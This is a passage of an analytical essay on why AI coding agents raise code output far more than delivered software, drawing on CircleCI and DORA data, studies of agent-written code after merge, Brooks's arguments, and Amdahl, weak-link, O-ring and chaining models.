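The largest dataset on this stage comes from CircleCI, a company that runs builds and tests for other firms. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows, or automated runs of builds and tests, from September 2025. The average number of daily runs was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median rose only 4%. CircleCI also separated runs on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, from runs on the main branch:

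| Change in daily runs over a year | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median team | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Top 10% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| Top 5% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI concludes that fewer than one team in 20 can absorb AI's extra code without slowing down. It sells a product meant to solve this problem, and its figures for the top teams are weak evidence. In the top 5%, pipeline runs across all branches rose by 96.8%, more than on feature branches or main branches alone. That can't happen within one fixed group of teams, so the figures probably come from separate rankings, and the teams that lead on feature branches may not lead on main branches. Bowley also points out in *More code, less delivery* that the average pipeline in the top group took six seconds, hardly enough time to build and test a real program.

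The median figures are less affected by a few unusual accounts, but they count runs rather than the amount of code merged. If developers put more into each merge, the number of main-branch runs can fall while just as much code is merged. CircleCI also didn't compare teams that used AI with teams that didn't. Even if less code did reach the main branch, slow review could be the reason.

Failed builds are a more direct sign of trouble with integration. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. CircleCI calculates that if the success rate fell from 90% to 70%, a team that merges five changes a day would spend an extra 250 hours a year fixing failures, assuming each takes an hour. A typical team of this kind has about five developers, who together work around 10,000 hours a year. They would lose 2.5% of their time if one person deals with each failure,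 or 12.5% if all five have to stop.

The build success rate has since improved to 76.7%, according to a CircleCI update using data from March 2026. Over the year, median activity rose 7.7% on feature branches and was flat on main branches. The 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs increased them by 72%, and they needed only 1.3 feature-branch runs for each main-branch run, compared with a median of 3.9. Their code may be easier to test, so other organisations might not be able to match these results.

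*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), in CircleCI's newsletter, gives the newest figures, from August 2026. It reports that success rates have recovered further and that developers now fix broken main branches sooner. Yet since the first report, the number of workflows active on a typical day has risen by 40% on feature branches and apparently by only 17% on main branches. Main-branch activity did not catch up as broken builds became less common, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle. The newsletter's explanation is that developers have too many unfinished changes competing for their attention.

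### What DORA's surveys found

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys technology workers about how quickly and reliably their teams deliver software. Its throughput measure combines how often teams deploy, how long a change takes to reach customers and how fast teams recover from a failed deployment. Its instability measure combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned responses to incidents.

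DORA (2024) found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput, 7.2% higher instability and 3.4% higher self-rated code quality. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, found that throughput was now higher among people who had adopted AI more, but so was instability.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating financial returns that draws on the earlier research, so it doesn't show whether the pattern changed again. Its sample calculator assumes that the share of failed deployments rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). Those failures could be expensive for customers and the company, but one more failed deployment in every hundred would offset very little of the extra code.

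TechTarget's *Google DORA* went too far in describing the 2024 delivery bottleneck as resolved. The 2025 survey used a new measure of AI adoption and didn't follow the same teams from year to year, so the change from 2024 doesn't prove that any particular team got faster.

Neither survey shows what AI caused. DORA compares the results reported by people in similar circumstances who have adopted AI to different degrees, all at one point in time. A team with good automated tests may find AI easier to use, but would ship quickly without it. A team that is behind schedule may turn to AI and also release things before they're ready. DORA's 2025 adoption score also includes how much people trust AI's output, which presumably falls when their AI-written code keeps failing.

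The surveys also provide little information about agents. In 2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works with little supervision.

### What happens to agents' code after it is merged?

Researchers can follow code in public projects for months after a merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* used pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and looked for reverts over the next 90 days:

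| Author | Merged pull requests with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Developers chose which agent to use for each task, and Codex may have got the easier ones, so its result doesn't show that it wrote the best code. The study detected reverts from the messages on later commits to the pull request's most-changed file, so it could have counted the removal of somebody else's change to that file. This may be why even the human rate looks so high.

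The study found no general rise in maintenance either. Without adjusting for the size of the pull request, agents' code needed about as much follow-up as people's, or less. With the adjustment, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people's. Most of that difference could come from size, since Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines and the median human one had 52. If each had 2.6 later commits, the rates would be 0.5 and 5.

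*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but they corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). This fits the finding in *Who Finishes the Job?* that agents' pull requests more often needed a later fix.

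The difference is much smaller in absolute terms. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. Agents made close to half of the fixes to agent-written code. Some of the remaining problems could still be serious, since an automated scan found severe security weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agents' contributions as in people's.

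Skipping review may also create repair work later. Xia and Miller found that when the share of pull requests a project merged without review was ten percentage points higher, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to people's. This correlation may not be causal, because careless projects may both skip review and use agents badly. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about companies that clear their review queues by approving changes unread.

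Xia and Miller describe an earlier, less encouraging study by He and colleagues of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automated checks. The added complexity persisted and eventually slowed the projects down.

The newer studies don't refute this, because code can work well for 90 days and still be hard to change two years later. Older tools may have written messier code, but a project can also become more complex because it contains more code, however good each piece is. Xia and Miller found some sign that problems accumulate. When the share of a project's code written by agents was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher.

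### How much time does repair take?

Some organisations see repair as a major drawback of AI. CircleCI attributed the main bottleneck to changes that break more often and take longer to fix, and DORA warns in its 2026 guide that "downstream chaos" can erase any return on AI. But a large percentage increase in a rare problem can add little work. If one pull request in 500 used to cause an incident and the rate tripled, it would still be about one in 167.

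Debugging took 9% of the working week in Microsoft's 2024 survey. Suppose all of that time is repair, the number of pull requests rises by 36%, as in Chen and Stratton's November data, and each one needs 49% more fixing. Repair would then take roughly 18% of the week if people did all of it at their old speed. If agents did half of it and needed no supervision, the figure would fall back to about 9%.

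Repair probably takes up an extra 0–10% of the working week, which is less than often claimed. The low end seems more likely for companies, because Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in bug reports per developer. The estimate doesn't include the extra time spent working in a more complex codebase, which could be greater than the time spent on bugs.

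## How much is absorbed by deciding what to build and coordinating people?

Besides writing, reviewing, testing and repairing code, teams have to decide what the software should do and agree on who does what. Writing code faster doesn't necessarily shorten that work. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the two best-known arguments that this work limits how fast people can produce software.

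### Coordination in larger teams

In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks explained why adding programmers to a project often fails to speed it up. Every new person needs training, which takes time from people who already know the project. And if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people who must coordinate. Doubling a team from six to twelve people more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 15 to 66.

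In Brooks's example, three people have four months to finish a job, but the first month's work takes them two months. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. By the end of the third month, the project is about as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which he admitted was an oversimplification.

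Agents could reduce the time spent coordinating by making teams smaller. If three people with agents can do the work of six, the team has 3 pairs to coordinate instead of 15. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, mostly at large technology companies, for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). One interviewee said that engineers now work across the whole program and sometimes no longer need to collaborate.

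But agents need coordinating too. A developer who runs five of them has only five lines of communication, but has to divide their attention among all five. Agents also need something like the training Brooks described, and some of what they need to know isn't written down. Another interviewee sometimes had to ask a colleague why a piece of code worked the way it did, "but the model has no way to ask".

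If teams stay the same size and everyone changes more of the program, each pair of colleagues has more work to coordinate. This is probably the more common case, because Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in the number of engineers after firms adopted agents. However, firms could have divided the same engineers into smaller teams.

### The difficulty of deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the work of making software into an essential part, working out what the program should do and how its pieces fit together, and an accidental part, expressing those ideas in a programming language. He argued that eliminating the accidental part couldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He believed the essential part already took most of the time, in which case eliminating the rest would less than double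 output. His earlier planning rule allowed one-sixth of a project's schedule for coding, close to coding's share of the week in the Microsoft surveys.

Brooks expected little help from AI because he thought deciding what code to write was harder than writing it. Today's agents do some of that harder work too. They choose designs, identify unusual cases and test whether the pieces work together, all of which Brooks would have called essential. So his argument no longer firmly limits how much AI can help programmers.

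An agent often can't tell from the code what customers want, or whose wishes should take priority when customers disagree. Brooks called deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of making software, partly because clients usually don't know.

### How a vague request becomes a wrong program

Suppose a one-line request for the invoice export button leaves five things undecided, such as whether to include cancelled invoices. A developer writing the code by hand would probably notice these gaps during two days of work and spend an hour getting answers. An agent could finish the button in twenty minutes by guessing. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, the agent gets all five right only 59% of the time. Otherwise, the button works but does something the customer didn't want, like counting cancelled invoices as income. The agent's tests may still pass, because they rely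 on the same guess.

The time lost by guessing depends on when somebody notices the mistake. If a customer finds it after release and fixing it takes eight hours of staff time, guessing adds an average of 3.3 hours per button, and asking questions for an hour first would have been quicker. If a colleague spots it in a demonstration and fixing it takes half an hour, guessing adds an average of 12 minutes, so building first makes sense. In both cases, the mistake adds code and perhaps another pull request, but customers still get one button.

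In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much it helps to settle such questions first. They had 72 people use ChatGPT to write one of two small programs. One program suggested meeting times that fitted a person's calendar, and its instructions mentioned "typical working hours" without defining them. A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template covering goals, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest filled in a detailed template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and ways to break ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

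| Average result | No specification | Short template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failures on tests of rules that must always hold | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failures on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Participants' error in predicting their pass rate | 23 points too high | 6 points too high | 22 points too low |

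The detailed template nearly halved failures, while the short one barely helped. The simple comparison between groups was clearly significant, but the difference between the detailed template and no specification wasn't significant in a second analysis that adjusted for other factors and multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered rules that the researchers found plausible but hadn't stated, so participants did better if they anticipated those rules, whereas at work they could have asked about them. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models are probably better at inferring unstated requirements.

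### Do teams spend more time coordinating?

The best data come from open-source projects in the autocomplete era. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) compared projects that used GitHub Copilot with projects that didn't, from January 2021 to December 2022. Copilot raised the number of merged pull requests by 5.9%. Part of the increase came from a 3.4% rise in the number of developers with merged work.

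The average pull request took 8% longer to merge and drew 6.5% more comments. Together with the rise in pull requests, that implies about 13% more discussion for 6% more merged work. Pull requests from occasional contributors were delayed more than those from the core team, probably because occasional contributors know the project less well. Even so, projects merged 4.1% more pull requests within three days than they would have without Copilot, so the extra coordination absorbed only part of the gain.

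Song and colleagues call the time to merge "coordination time", but much of it is code review. Their result therefore overlaps with the review delays in company data, so adding the two would count the same loss twice.

A 2025 study co-written by Manuel Hoffmann found that AI led open-source developers to shift from project management, including code review, to writing code. "You can do it by yourself now," Hoffmann says in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. But Song and colleagues found that core developers completed more reviews after Copilot arrived. Both results could be right if developers did more of both kinds of work, with coding growing faster.

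Evidence from workplaces is more recent but weaker. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed the office two days a week and interviewed about forty people, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Employees took on more tasks and worked faster and for longer after adopting AI. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes their finding that people ran several agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off. Some engineers also had to help colleagues who had used AI to build incomplete software.

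That help is coordination work that wouldn't appear in the helper's own count of finished tasks. But the study covers one company and doesn't measure the time lost, and some of the revived tasks may have been worth doing.

Scientific American also cites data from Multitudes, a company that sells engineering analytics, on more than 500 developers. They merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. The additional out-of-hours commits are weak evidence of longer hours, because people who commit more throughout the day would also commit more in the evening.

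Interviews by Lyu and colleagues from February to May 2026 suggest that some companies know little about what they gain from AI-generated code. At one organisation, the amount of such code went from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee was sure that the tool was useful but had no way to tell what the extra code was worth. Low-value tasks or poor measurement could explain some of this, so the case doesn't show that coordination absorbed the value.

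Several interviewees said that gathering requirements and dealing with other teams had always been the slow part, and that faster coding had merely made this obvious. If they are right, this work now takes up a larger share of each project's time, even if it takes no longer than before.

### Do written specifications help?

One popular remedy is spec-driven development, in which a developer and an agent write down what the software should do before the agent builds it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, almost all added since the start of 2025. They also interviewed 21 people who use the method, eight of whom had created tools for it, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments.

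Most users said that agents were more reliable with a specification, and some said that answering the agent's questions helped them work out what they wanted. In a few organisations, specifications also replaced some conversations between developers and product managers. But the users couldn't separate these benefits from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit that compared working from specifications with ordinary prompting wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its runs with specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Most people therefore reserved specifications for large tasks.

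Specifications also go out of date. Suppose a developer changes the automatic logout time from 30 minutes to 60 without updating the specification. The next agent to read the specification may change the time back to 30. Agents can check for such mismatches, but a person still has to decide whether the code or the document is right.

Many people let an agent draft the specification and then read only part of it, so they can miss places where the agent misunderstood them. Developers also don't always build from the specification they have. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that only 39% of added lines in the student projects it studied came from commits that pointed to an existing specification.

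There is little controlled evidence. In addition to the ChatGPT experiment, *CodeSpec* (2026) tested five agents, all using the same underlying model, on 200 programming tasks. The agent that worked from executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks, passed 49.9% of the tests and cost 16 cents per task. The others passed 37.1% to 46.1% and cost 9 to 15 cents. This suggests that specifications help agents build what someone has asked for. Because the benchmark's designers had already decided what each program should do, the results don't show whether specifications help people ask for the right thing.

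Farrag overstates the case in arguing that the main limit on dependable AI-assisted software is how carefully people specify it, rather than how capable the models are. Farrag's test was a small pilot in three teams, and the sharp rise in Claude Code's effect after Opus 4.5 came out suggests that better models still matter a lot.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a better experiment. Some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, some would write one but not share it with the agent, and some would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from making developers think first, and a few minutes of planning might work as well as a long document.

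### The case for building first

Brooks doubted that anyone could write a complete specification in advance. He thought clients had to try some versions of a product before they could say exactly what they wanted, so he recommended rapid prototyping. Agents greatly reduce the work of building prototypes. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that product managers now build a demo first, sometimes before writing any requirements. *Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also identified rapid prototyping as a common theme in 57 YouTube videos by software practitioners, though people who make videos about AI coding are probably keener on it than most.

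If a team builds three versions of an export button, shows them to customers and ships the best one, it writes three times as much code for one feature, but the customers may get a much better button. Some of the gap between code written and software shipped may therefore come from teams writing extra code to make better decisions.

This argument seems right for features that people can judge by trying them, but it works less well for rules that a demo doesn't reveal. Brooks noted that prototypes typically don't handle errors and exceptions, and a customer who likes the export button won't notice that it also lets a clerk export a manager's invoices. Customers also have limited time to try things, so a team that can build ten versions may still get useful reactions to only two or three. None of these sources measures whether teams that build more prototypes end up with more successful products.

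### What would measure the loss?

Researchers have measured this loss much less well than the loss to review. A pull request records when review starts and ends, but nobody routinely records how long a team spent deciding what to build, or whether a change failed because of a mistake in the code or in the request.

By a rough calculation, design and coordination could absorb much of the time AI saves on coding. In Microsoft's 2024 survey, communication, meetings and system design together took 18% of developers' week. A team that built twice as many features, each needing as much discussion and design as before, would spend another 18% of the week on this work. Eliminating coding would free only the 11% that developers spent on new features. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since many meetings have nothing to do with new features and agents can help with design.

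Better data would track each request from the day someone first suggested it, including how long it waited for a decision, how many hours people spent discussing it, and whether customers were still using the result three months later. Teams would also need to record whether each piece of rework came from a coding mistake, a misunderstanding or a change of mind. Chen and Stratton's data include calendars as well as tickets, so they may already be able to check whether engineers spent more hours in meetings per finished ticket after their firms adopted agents.

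## Which model explains the gap: Amdahl's law, weak links or O-ring?

The rough estimates for repair, meetings and design all use the same reasoning: when AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. Economists have formalized this idea in several ways. Amdahl's law, which deals only with time, nearly explains why finished work has grown so little, but it doesn't explain why code has grown so much more. The weak-link model addresses that difference, though its main estimate depends heavily on line counts. Unlike these two, the O-ring and chaining models include mistakes and checking.

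### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer can't speed up the part of a calculation that has to run in sequence. The same logic applies to a team that uses AI for only some of its work.

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them coding. If agents make coding ten times as fast, coding takes 3 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the feature takes 73. The team can now finish 137 features in the time it used to need for 100. If coding took no time, the feature would still take 70 hours and the team could finish 143.

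If coding is a share p of the work and AI makes coding s times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(1 − p + p/s). The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Once coding is ten times as fast, further speed adds little. A team gains more from an agent that takes over another part of the job.

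Amdahl's law assumes that each finished item needs coding and other work in the same proportions as before, so it doesn't account for a team shifting towards work that AI does well. In METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, Amdahl's law gives a 1.7-fold gain, but the value of the day's work rises 2.2-fold because the engineer shifts towards pull requests.

The formula also assumes that faster coding doesn't change the code's quality. Suppose review took 10 of the feature's original 100 hours, and agent-written code takes twice as long to review. The feature then takes 83 hours instead of 73, and the gain drops from 37% to 20%.

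Chen and Stratton's company data allow a rough test of Amdahl's law. In the November version, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while pull requests rose by 35.7%, so each pull request took about 43% less coding labour, which makes coding about 1.75 times as fast. If coding took 11% to 20% of the week before agents, as the surveys suggest, the law implies 5% to 9% more finished work. The estimated rise in resolved tickets was 13.7%, with a plausible range from about zero to 27%. The prediction falls within that range, and it would be closer to the central estimate if it included the help that agents give with debugging and tests.

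Amdahl's law predicts the intermediate stages poorly. It assumes that every feature needs the same amount of code, so lines, pull requests and finished features should all rise by the same 5% to 9%. At these companies, lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, and the mismatch is far larger on GitHub. Teams must be writing more code for each feature they finish, contrary to that assumption.

### The weak-link model

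Demirer and colleagues built their model to explain why gains shrink from one stage to the next. They treat the six stages in the GitHub data, from lines of code to releases, as a production line. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with effort, such as assembling lines into a correct file or deciding which commits belong in a pull request. Extra lines can make up for too little effort, but each additional batch helps less.

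Suppose the output of one stage rises by a factor of A while effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The parameter θ (theta) measures how much a stage depends on material from the stage below. For small changes, 1% more lines produces θ% more files. The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces another. When σ is close to zero, a stage needs material and effort in nearly fixed proportions, so extra lines add almost nothing without extra effort. When σ is 1, the gain is A^θ, which keeps growing as A grows. For any σ below 1, the gain has an upper limit, however much code is added.

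Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete directly affects only the writing of lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete raised the number of lines 3.28 times. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so the number of files should rise by 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the prediction for commits, and so on up to releases. Both columns of predictions below come from this kind of calculation, and the last column gives the GitHub estimates.

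| Stage | Predicted from 3.28 times the lines | Predicted from unlimited lines | Observed with autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

With these values, autocomplete has already produced nearly all the extra releases that writing code faster could. Unlimited lines of code would raise releases by 9.4%, compared with 9.1% from slightly more than three times as many lines.

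The ceiling is so low because the losses compound over five steps. If G is the growth factor at a stage, 1 − 1/G³ shrinks by a quarter at every step, so only 24% of it is left after five steps. Together, the five steps behave like a single step in which code has a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.75.

A tool's effect on releases therefore depends heavily on where it enters the sequence. If a tool directly doubled the number of pull requests, the gain would have to pass through only two more steps, and releases would rise by 25%, well over twice the increase from unlimited lines of code.

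#### Jones's bound

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − θ + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law with θ as coding's share of the work. The assumptions behind the two models differ, however. In Amdahl's law, people spend the time they save on the rest of the work, which code can't replace, whereas in the weak-link model, effort at the later stages is fixed but extra code can partly replace it.

The ceiling in this case is 1/(1 − θ). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same bound to a whole economy. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a share s of spending, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). For example, if software made up 2% of spending, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. According to Conversable Economist's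 *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

Automating a stage can also bring gains that grow over time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates, in a preliminary analysis of US data, that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If AI took over code review, review might speed up with every new model, as coding has.

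### How well does the weak-link model fit?

For autocomplete, the model's predictions for files, projects and releases are all well within the margin of error. For pull requests, it predicts a 19% rise, but the estimate is 11% with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The fit is a weak test because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers. They also used the same two values at every stage, although assembling lines into a file is very different from deciding to publish a release. The five estimates don't all cover the same developers, since the figure for releases includes only about a quarter of the developers behind the figure for files. The researchers call their production function highly stylized and its parameters suggestive.

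A bigger problem is that the low value of σ depends mainly on one number, the 228% rise in lines. Files rose by only 51%, and the model can reproduce such a steep first drop, from lines to files, only if σ is well below 1. But wordier code would cause the same drop. Demirer and colleagues argue that wordiness isn't a concern for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. That seems too confident, since a developer in a hurry can easily accept ten lines where five would do.

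Suppose autocomplete made code 1.83 times as long for the same work. This is only an illustration, since the number is Kwa's rough figure from METR's trial of later tools. Adjusted for that extra length, the rise in lines would be 1.79 times instead of 3.28. With σ = 1 and θ = 0.7, the formula would then predict growth factors of 1.50, 1.33, 1.22, 1.15 and 1.10 for the five later stages, which are nearly as close to the observed values as the original predictions were.

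With σ = 1, however, releases have no ceiling. The table shows how the ceiling depends on σ when θ is held at 0.75.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that unlimited lines could add to releases |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 125% |
| 1 | No limit |

The GitHub data are good evidence that gains shrink between coding and release, but much weaker evidence that faster coding can never add more than about 9%.

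Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at the later stages fixed, because the model has no simple solution when developers choose how to divide their time. But the companies Chen and Stratton studied shifted labour from coding to review, which should let more of the coding gain reach releases than the formula predicts. The model's last stage also doesn't quite match the data, because Demirer and colleagues interpret its output as the quality of the released software but compare it with the number of releases.

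#### What happens with agents

The researchers then asked what would happen if agents only produced more lines, as autocomplete does. They kept the same θ and σ and started from the rise in lines that each kind of agent caused.

| Stage | Interactive agents: predicted | Interactive agents: observed | Autonomous agents: predicted | Autonomous agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.58 | 2.87 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
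| Commits | 1.32 | 2.09 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Pull requests | 1.20 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 1.72 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.20 | no estimate | no estimate |

Gains from interactive agents exceeded the predictions at every stage, and those in files, commits and pull requests were about three times as large as predicted. Gains from autonomous agents roughly matched the predictions, except for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents do some of the work at the middle stages directly, as well as supplying more lines of code to the people working there.

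That is plausible, since agents edit whole files and open pull requests. But the misfit doesn't prove it, because the model would also predict too little if the true σ were higher than 0.25.

A better test starts from pull requests, since neither kind of agent worked directly on the later stages. For interactive agents, the formula predicts that 65% more pull requests should lead to 34% more projects and 21% more releases. The observed increases are 26% and 20%, so the prediction for releases is almost exactly right. The formula does much worse for autonomous agents. It predicts 36% more projects from 72% more pull requests, but the estimated increase is 14%.

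The formula's match with the releases data may also be partly luck. If Docker's effect fairly measures how much a busy spell adds, interactive agents raised releases by only 8%, which is less than the formula predicts.

### The O-ring model

A feature can pass through every stage on time and still be useless because of one mistake. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes this kind of failure. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Kremer assumed a product has value only if every step goes well, so his model multiplies the qualities of the steps together.

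Suppose the invoice export button takes ten tasks, from understanding the request to releasing the code, and people get each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the success rate on one task falls to 85%, that chance drops to about 54%.

Now suppose agents take over five of the ten tasks and get each right 85% of the time. The chance of a good button falls to 0.34. Even if the agents let the team build twice as many features, it would have only 15% more good ones. A team can therefore write much more code and gain little from it, even if no work waits in a queue.

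In the open-source projects that Xia and Miller tracked, bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. If faults affected each line independently, a 50-line feature would have a 13% chance of going without a bug fix in that time if an agent wrote it, and a 25% chance if a person did. But a single mistake often affects many lines at once, so the real difference is probably smaller. Many of the faults were easy enough for an agent to fix. These losses probably explain part of the gap, but they are hardly large enough to cancel out an eightfold rise in code.

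#### What people do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's idea to workers who hand some of their tasks over to AI. In their model, workers spend the freed time on their remaining tasks and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In the version Imas describes, a worker has h hours and n equally important tasks. Each task gets h/n hours, and its quality is a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If AI takes over k tasks, each remaining one gets h/(n − k) hours, so its quality rises to a × h/(n − k).

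Output is sure to rise if the AI does its tasks at least as well as the worker did. It can rise even if the AI does them worse, because the worker's other tasks improve. By working through the multiplication, we can find how good the AI has to be. Its quality, as a fraction of the worker's original quality, must exceed (1 − k/n) raised to the power (n − k)/k. For a job with ten tasks, that comes to:

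- 39% if the AI takes over one task
- 50% if it takes over five
- 77% if it takes over nine

The standard rises as the AI does more of the job, because there are fewer human tasks left to compensate for its mistakes.

This version of the model greatly exaggerates the benefit. If an AI takes over one task in ten and does it exactly as well as the worker did, each of the other nine tasks gets 11% more time. Multiplying nine improvements of 11% makes output 2.6 times as large, whereas Amdahl's law gives a gain of 11%. The 2.6 figure is too high because quality doesn't usually rise in proportion to time. A developer who spends twice as long choosing a date format won't make it twice as good. The model is more useful for showing that saved time can improve the remaining work than for predicting by how much.

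Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in large steps, even when the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Pay can rise for workers who still control a bottleneck. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. A developer, similarly, might spend less time typing and more time checking whether the export button gives a clerk access to a manager's files.

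A firm has more incentive to automate a worker's last remaining task than an earlier one. Imas compares spending $10 million to automate one of a worker's twenty tasks with spending the same amount to automate the only task left. The firm still needs the worker for the other nineteen tasks after the first investment, but it can save the whole salary after the second. Similarly, an AI tool that finds bugs saves a human reviewer some time, but one that the firm trusts to approve changes can take over the reviewer's role.

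### The chaining model

An AI tool may save little time if a person has to check its work after every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the last one.

If any step in a chain fails, the AI has to repeat the whole chain. So if one attempt takes a person t minutes to set up and check, the expected human time is t divided by the chance that every step succeeds. That chance is the product of the steps' success rates, as in Kremer's model.

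Suppose an agent works through four steps on the export button: planning the change, writing the code, writing the tests and preparing the pull request. A developer needs 30 minutes to brief the agent and check each attempt. The table shows the developer's expected time in minutes.

| Agent's success rate at each step | Check after every step | Check after every second step | Check only at the end |
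|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 375 | 1,172 |
| 60% | 200 | 167 | 231 |
| 80% | 150 | 94 | 73 |
| 95% | 126 | 66 | 37 |

When the agent is unreliable, it is quickest for the developer to check every step. Once the success rate passes 50%, checking every second step is quicker, and above about 71%, checking only at the end is quickest. A gradual improvement in the agent can therefore suddenly change how people work, as the number of checks falls from four to two and then to one.

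The order of the steps also matters, even when the AI's abilities stay the same. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give an example in which each step takes a worker five units of time to do by hand, or one unit to delegate to the AI and check. The AI always succeeds at half the steps and nearly always fails at the others. With ten steps, doing everything by hand takes 50 units. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the worker checks the AI's work five times and does five steps by hand, which takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come one after another, the AI can do them as one chain that the worker checks once, and the total falls to 26.

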